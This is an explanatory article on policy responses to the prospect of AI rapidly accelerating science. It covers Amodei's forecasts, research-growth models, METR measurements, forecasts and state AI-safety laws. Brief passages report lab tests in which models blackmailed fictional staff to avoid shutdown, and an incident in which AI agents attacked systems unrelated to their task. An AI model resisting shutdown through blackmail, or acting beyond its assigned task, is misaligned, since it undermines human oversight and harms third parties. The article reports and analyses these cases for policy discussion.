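# Policy responses to the prospect of very rapid scientific progress from advanced AI

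## What future are these policies meant for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps scientists and programmers. Some of the people who build it expect that within a few years AI systems will outperform the best human experts in most fields, run as millions of copies, and do decades' worth of scientific research in a few years. Governments, companies and donors have proposed measures to prepare for this, including disclosure laws, limits on the pace of AI development, export controls, new taxes and reform of the agencies that approve medicines. Many of the proposals come from Dario Amodei, a former biologist. He wants governments to regulate AI, and he runs Anthropic, which makes its money by selling AI models such as Claude.

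### Models, chips and compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers train it by having computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model's outputs fit chosen examples and tasks. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the product of a very expensive training run without paying for it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

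Training and running an AI model both require specialised chips, housed by the thousand in datacenters. The computing power these chips supply is known as compute. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report, produced by more than 100 experts, attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms and larger, better datasets. Compute is the most tangible of these, so it is the easiest for a government to withhold. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck to the kind of AI he has in mind. He also relies on scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks.

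Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Amodei describes it as a spectrum in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. At the mundane end, models write code that filters training data, or they make the chips' arithmetic more efficient. Companies have used models in these ways for years. At the other end is "full" recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei said in late November 2026 that AI could not yet do this but might soon.

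It is harder to say how far along the spectrum the companies have come. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. The amount of code is a loose measure of progress, since programmers can write much more of it without learning proportionally more. A more informative figure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

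### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) described what AI could do for human welfare if everything went right. He defined a level of AI as the starting point for his forecasts and called it "powerful AI" because he found the more common term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), imprecise and overhyped. He repeated the definition in January 2026, and it underlies nearly everything he has proposed since.

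Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. With only a chat window, it could do little more than give excellent advice, so Amodei also gives it everything a remote worker would have: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct an experiment or give people instructions. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

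The AI also works alone on tasks that people give it, which can take hours, days or weeks. It carries them out as a capable employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. Human attention therefore no longer limits how much work gets done, and no human is watching most of the steps.

Amodei estimated that the chips used to train the model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, a number he matched to the datacenters he expected by about 2027. Another copy needs only chips to run on, not the decades it takes to educate another human expert. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That figure does not depend on AI systems becoming faster than they were in 2024, when they could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tended to be slower and newer chips faster, and the two effects had roughly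 cancelled out. In a week, a copy does ten weeks' thinking at ten times human speed and nearly two years' worth at a hundred times.

Finally, the copies can work on unrelated problems or work together, with some of them specially trained for particular jobs. Because they can divide up a research programme, a million copies would amount to an institution. Amodei summarises the whole as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

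Cells do not grow any faster because a quicker mind is running the experiment, and for that reason Amodei does not expect the world to change overnight. His guess is that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years; he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years' worth in one. What he hopes for in that time includes:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
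- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

He admits that no rigorous method lies behind the list and expects it to be wrong in its details.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible, citing his 2024 essay. In that essay he had made the narrower claim that 20% annual growth was a "dream scenario" for developing countries, with half coming from AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, but they were catching up with richer countries, and a rich country would have to reach that rate through invention. The difference between 10% and 20% matters for any plan to fund public programmes from this growth,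 because an economy doubles in about seven years at 10% and in under four at 20%.

### A country of 50 million geniuses

Amodei published the darker companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The warnings rest on a thought experiment in which a new country appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as anyone else. Amodei thinks a competent national security adviser to a major state would report that the country was the most serious national security threat in a century, and perhaps ever.

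The numbers are illustrative, and little depends on their exact values. In the same passage Amodei describes AI running hundreds of times faster than people, and in June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* raised the country's population to 100 million, with 10 million geniuses each for military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. The analogy is imperfect because a real country has its own government and territory, while these geniuses run on chips that some company owns, inside some state's borders. Amodei adds that their motives could be anything from complete obedience to something quite alien. The adviser therefore has to ask both who commands the geniuses and what they might do without commands, and Amodei identifies five dangers.

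The AI might act on aims of its own. Amodei says making a model is more like growing something than building it, and the results can surprise its developers. In laboratory tests, Claude models told they would be shut down sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown, and other developers' models often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial, but Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards. He rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, or even that theory alone shows it is probable.

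Even if the AI obeys, people can misuse it for destruction. Killing with a plague has so far required both the desire and the skill, and Amodei thinks few people have both, because someone able to make a biological weapon usually has a doctorate, a career and a great deal to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas, also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise. An AI that could coach an average person through the work for weeks or months would supply that expertise. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most disturbed people lack the patience for such a project or don't want to commit this kind of violence. He considers that weak protection, since a single exception could kill millions.

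Amodei worries more about people misusing AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. Fleets of autonomous drones, and software that can read every citizen's messages, would remove that check. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest risk, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic states that host large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own.

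A peaceful country of geniuses could still disrupt the economy. Amodei stands by his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also fears that wealth could become so concentrated that ordinary people, no longer needed to run the economy, would lose their influence over governments.

The last group of dangers is the indirect effects of rapid scientific progress. Medicine might extend lifespans or alter human intelligence within a few years, before anyone had worked out how to live with the results. People might become addicted to AI companions or lose their sense of purpose.

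### Which measures go with which danger

A measure that reduces one of these dangers can worsen another. Taking the time to build AI carefully may let an autocracy catch up, and a government that hunts hard enough for bioterrorists may end up watching everyone. The table lists only the main danger each measure targets.

| Measure | What it would do | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Make developers publish safety tests and report incidents | AI acting on its own aims; misuse for destruction |
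| Testing | Have outsiders test frontier models, and let governments block dangerous ones | AI acting on its own aims; misuse for destruction |
| Speed limits | Slow the use of new models to build better ones | AI acting on its own aims |
| Export controls | Keep advanced chips and chip-making tools from rivals, chiefly China | Misuse to seize power |
| International agreements | Commit rival governments to shared limits | AI acting on its own aims; misuse for destruction |
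| Taxes and income support | Share the gains with people who lose work or wages | Economic disruption |
| Philanthropy | Give away fortunes made from AI | Economic disruption |
| Reform of scientific institutions | Help drug regulators and similar bodies cope with many more discoveries | Indirect effects of fast science |
| Limits on state and company power | Restrict uses such as mass surveillance, and divide control over AI | Misuse to seize power |

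Fast science gets the least detailed treatment. Amodei lists defences against each of the other four dangers, but for the indirect effects he offers only the hope that trustworthy AI will help people see the problems coming. Even the reform of scientific institutions only partly fits its row, because in June Amodei wrote that he worried more about regulators delaying new medicines than about their missing important risks.

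### How Amodei's position hardened

In January 2026 Amodei wanted disclosure laws first, and stronger rules if stronger evidence appeared. He called stopping AI or even slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable" because autocracies would continue regardless, and allowed only for a modest delay, made possible by denying them chips. On 4 June two of his colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of frontier models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The same month Amodei declared disclosure insufficient and called for mandatory outside testing, with government power to block releases. The company's accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, added regular risk reports to what California and New York already required. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,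 was telling developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued that recursive self-improvement had sped AI up drastically since about the summer, and he cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, two other AI companies, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that included a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, but still rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. Much of this follows his January position that restrictions should grow with the evidence, but his call for companies in democracies to slow down reverses what he wrote then.

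Amodei has a large stake in the outcome. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 each, and they traded at about $99 on the morning of 30 November, the day he announced his latest plans. His forecasts of what AI will do unavoidably describe what Anthropic hopes to sell. A slowdown that binds everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, and chip controls hold back Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and was preparing to tell investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf would rather not entrust Amodei with so much power. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also reports doubts about the company's warning.

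Self-interest does not make the warnings false, and some outsiders find them too mild. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Anthropic understates both the risks of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Anthropic itself has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But The Straits Times also reported that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Anthropic has committed to only 14.

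## How likely is it that science speeds up this much?

Amodei's figure of a tenfold speed-up in biology was a guess. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at the non-profit Forethought, reached a similar figure for technology as a whole and explained how they calculated it. They compare the growth of the human research workforce with that of a workforce of AI models.

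### A century in a decade

Human research effort, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers it would take to match the contribution of all the AI systems in use. In 2025 that number was small but growing fast. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so the same chips could run ten times as many copies. Companies were also expanding their stock of chips for running models about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends make the AI workforce grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This excludes any gain from the copies becoming more capable.

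While the AI workforce is small, even this growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI systems together can do about as much of the thinking in research as all human researchers do (parity), the total grows at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible in well under one.

Ten times the progress takes much more than ten times the effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model of economic growth and concluded that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold in that decade, or roughly to double every year. The number is so large because, by a rough estimate, a hundred years of effort growing at 4% a year adds up to about 1,250 years of work at today's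 level, and ten years of annual doubling gives a similar total.

Their conservative case assumes that power shortages end the growth in training compute just as AI reaches parity, and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement in its own software. Better algorithms still raise efficiency 2.5-fold a year, and the number of chips available for running models still doubles. Together these give fivefold growth a year, or about ten million-fold over a decade. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion, which contradicts its table.) In their model, that growth yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress in the decade. If the number of chips for running models stopped growing too, better algorithms alone would give nearly 10,000-fold growth, though it is doubtful that algorithms would keep improving at that pace with no new chips to test them on.

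Ten-million-fold growth against a required 600-fold amounts to fivefold growth a year against twofold, a margin that a few wrong guesses could eliminate. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, to allow for experiments and equipment. That allowance is an assumption, and the argument depends heavily on it. If research needs experiments in nearly fixed proportion to thought, extra thinkers soon run out of useful things to do.

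### Longer tasks

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns how close parity is. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. It then gives each model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results:

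P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, though people often misread the horizon as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon refers to work that would take a newly hired professional two hours; someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

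From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, which raises annual growth from a little over threefold to about tenfold. Public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, with the later figure measured on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

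The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the January version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, that makes the recent gains on long tasks more impressive.

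A more serious doubt is whether success on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to the rest of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct, as with choosing a research direction.

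OpenAI's records of its own work are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters are badly misled. Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores and calculated that September's best models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. At the same success rate, the companies' internal data implied tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction rather than a METR measurement, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But these problems are unlikely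 to account for the whole gap, which is more than a hundredfold.

### AI's effect on AI research

METR assessed directly whether Anthropic's AI progress had sped up. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

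AI may not have caused all of the near-doubling in pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI had made progress about 70% faster than it would otherwise have been.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. A deeper problem, raised by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no natural unit. Unlike degrees on a thermometer, points on a capability index may not all represent the same improvement, so "twice as fast" may partly reflect how the index is scaled. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where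 answers are easy to check, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

Readers cannot settle the matter because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses in the report that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's conclusion still deserves weight because its staff saw the hidden evidence and, as Mowshowitz notes, had not expected a substantial speed-up.

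### Thirty-two famous problems

Mathematics provides the most dramatic evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked which of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. By this count, the pace had risen more than sixtyfold. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models on 20 November.

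AI appears to do more than search quickly for counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21%, in the results that OpenAI published on 6 October, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The model solved 63% of the 372 outright, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 in computing for each result. It produced nothing to publish on more than nine in ten of the 4,000.

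The number of papers that mention a result shows how well known it is, which is a poor guide to its effect on the rest of science. In *The Mathocalypse*, an account of the October results, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but expects some in time as people absorb the ideas. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted that AI would speed up fields that advance by reasoning alone before those that need slow or costly experiments, and in mathematics their prediction has proved right sooner than they had reason to expect. None of these measurements covers medicine or manufacturing.

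### Experiments and factories

Mathematicians need little besides time to think, but experiments also take time to carry out. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however clever its designers are, and a pilot plant must be built before anyone can learn from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such delays will slow science and that adding more thinkers without more equipment brings diminishing returns.

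They reply that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine made no progress. The overall claim could then still be true, but a decade like that would bring none of Amodei's cures, which are much of what people want from faster science. Such a decade would also need quite different policies.

Their better reply is that abundant thinking makes each experiment more useful. Researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of labour into choosing which experiments to run, getting more from old data and simulating whatever a computer can simulate. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, which in some ways would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But a predicted structure is only a starting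 point for finding a drug, which must still be tested in people.

AI could also direct human technicians to run many more experiments at once, and later have robots run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build more robots, factories and power plants, and industry could then expand without waiting for human labour. They concede that people would have to build the early machines, and in 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". This expansion by robots is the step in their argument with the least evidence.

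AI research has its own bottlenecks, because testing an idea for a better model usually means training one. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress will probably lag behind the amount of code written and the number of experiments run. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest can't be sped up, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Readers of an analysis by Kwa, the first author of the time-horizon paper, debated this limit, and one reported that AI let teams test more product ideas without raising the share that turned out to be good.

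### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-developed case for slower change. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed almost everything over decades. They separate inventing a method from building products, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganising work around them, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings, production lines and staff.

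Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, and with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also doubt that intelligence alone confers much power. A brilliant but unreliable adviser gets limited authority, and organisations have many ways to audit and restrict the machines they use.

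Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend a policy of resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from AI, whoever causes it. Governments would fund research on AI's risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, build up their own technical expertise, and strengthen defences such as cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power in the companies that kept access, and would leave society unprepared if a restricted model leaked.

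Adoption has been faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons suggest. By Todd's count in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold at the time of writing in 2026. Customers are paying for AI but may not yet have reorganised their work. The companies building AI are also its keenest users, which is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because a feedback loop inside a few companies can run before hospitals and law firms change.

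In November 2025 the two sceptics narrowed their claim. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with members of the AI Futures Project, they accepted that a sufficiently strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Both camps supported transparency and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI. A year later Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was unsurprised that models fell short on them.

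### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 brought its forecasts forward sharply. Every author now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so most of the doubts about METR's assessment also apply to this forecast, and it should not count as separate confirmation of that assessment.

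Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation was 2040 in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. Some of his reasons appear in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), where he and Matthew Barnett had argued that research explains only a modest part of productivity growth and that researchers' jobs include many tasks that reasoning alone cannot do.

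The two camps disagree less than their dates of 2027 and 2040 suggest, partly because the dates refer to different achievements. Erdil's slower forecast still includes about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. A government relying on that forecast would therefore be planning around a one-in-five chance of enormous upheaval within little more than two years. Even the faster forecast covers only what AI can do. The pace of progress in medicine or industry would then depend on the physical limits, and neither side has much data on those.

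### Policies for a slower future

Some measures would be worth having even if Erdil is right. Public reporting on how much AI speeds up AI research is the clearest case, since it costs little and companies now hold the best evidence internally. Both Naam, who doubts the acceleration, and Mowshowitz, who fears it, want to see more of Anthropic's data. Better cybersecurity also protects against human hackers, and earlier detection of epidemics also helps against natural diseases. Income support that begins only when people lose their jobs would cost little if few do.

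If progress is slow, the serious mistakes would come from spending money or removing safeguards in advance. If a government promises benefits based on 10% annual growth and gets 2%, its economy after ten years will be less than half the size it planned for. Weakening the tests for new medicines to prepare for a surge of discoveries would expose patients to worse drugs if the surge never came. A permanent limit on the pace of AI development would delay useful products and protect the leading companies from competition while preventing little harm. Chip controls would also be less useful, because China would have more time to build its own chip industry.

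Waiting for certainty is risky too. If the AI Futures Project is right, a legislature that begins drafting when the evidence is beyond dispute will finish too late. One compromise is to pass strict rules now that take effect only when AI's contribution to research crosses a measured threshold. Anthropic's own reporting shows how hard such a threshold could be to apply. In August the company said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed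 the company's early-warning threshold.

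## Should governments act before the dangers are clear?

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The governor vetoed it, and the narrower law that followed took effect in January 2026, almost two years after the first bill, which is fast for a legislature. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, while in only four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies.

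A general speed-up in science would make the mismatch worse. In a thought experiment from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day. Human thinking would not speed up along with technology, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules.

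### Why early rules tend to miss

Legislating sooner is difficult because a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new, and the technology is hard to control once its effects are obvious. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the technology scholar David Collingridge. In 2019 the best language models could barely write coherently, so legislators had little reason to draft rules about AI attacking banks. By 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger to banks and infrastructure plain, but many businesses already relied on AI.

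The economist Friedrich Hayek identified a different problem, which is that no central authority can collect all the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is spread among millions of people. Amodei applies this to regulators, who often know too little to judge complicated trade-offs and so write rules that are burdensome and ineffective. The problem is milder in one respect for frontier AI, because a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and a law can require them to disclose some of it.

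Anthropic met both problems in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules. Amodei says that when the company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

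Hayek's argument is an objection only to detailed rules, but Collingridge's is also an objection to waiting. The sensible course therefore depends on how easily a government could undo a mistake. For example, a government can easily repeal a requirement to publish documents, but nobody can recall stolen copies of a model's weights.

### The bill California rejected

Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) at a cost above $100 million, according to AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and adopt a written safety protocol. The bill would have barred developers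 from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

If a violation hurt people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could be as much as $100 million.

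The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it involved no licensing. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly just required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Most of the industry disagreed. OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design after late amendments. Anthropic (2024), which had secured many of those amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs"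 but that it was not certain of this.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether AI was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. Wiener replied, in a press release from the California State Senate, that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions, since voluntary commitments are unenforceable and Congress was paralysed.

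The Chamber's argument about duplication is weaker now. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois still cited Congress's unwillingness to act as his reason for signing a state law, the Daily Herald reported. Newsom's objection to using size as the test remains stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, two years after one company trains a model just above the 10²⁶ line, another could match it with roughly a ninth of the compute and fall outside the law. This matters for dangers such as biological weapons, because a capability can remain deadly after it stops being new.

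### Disclosure first

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations, and an analysis by the California State Assembly described it as much narrower and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it that September. The law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold he had criticised a year earlier. A badly placed threshold does less harm to innovation when developers' main duty is to publish information, but it still leaves small, dangerous models uncovered.

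Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Amodei therefore argues that developers should first disclose their safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents. Scientists and the public could then see how the risks develop, and legislators could use the evidence to write narrow rules against the worst of them. Anthropic supported SB 53 and the later laws in New York and Illinois for these reasons.

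Such laws add little to Anthropic's burden, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53's preamble acknowledges. The laws mainly make it harder for a company to stop publishing its framework, and they make its promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

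### Three laws on one template

New York's legislature initially wanted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to bar the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). Technology companies pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with the text of California's law. The compromise, described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, used much of California's text and dropped the ban on risky releases.

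Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws use the same core template. Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

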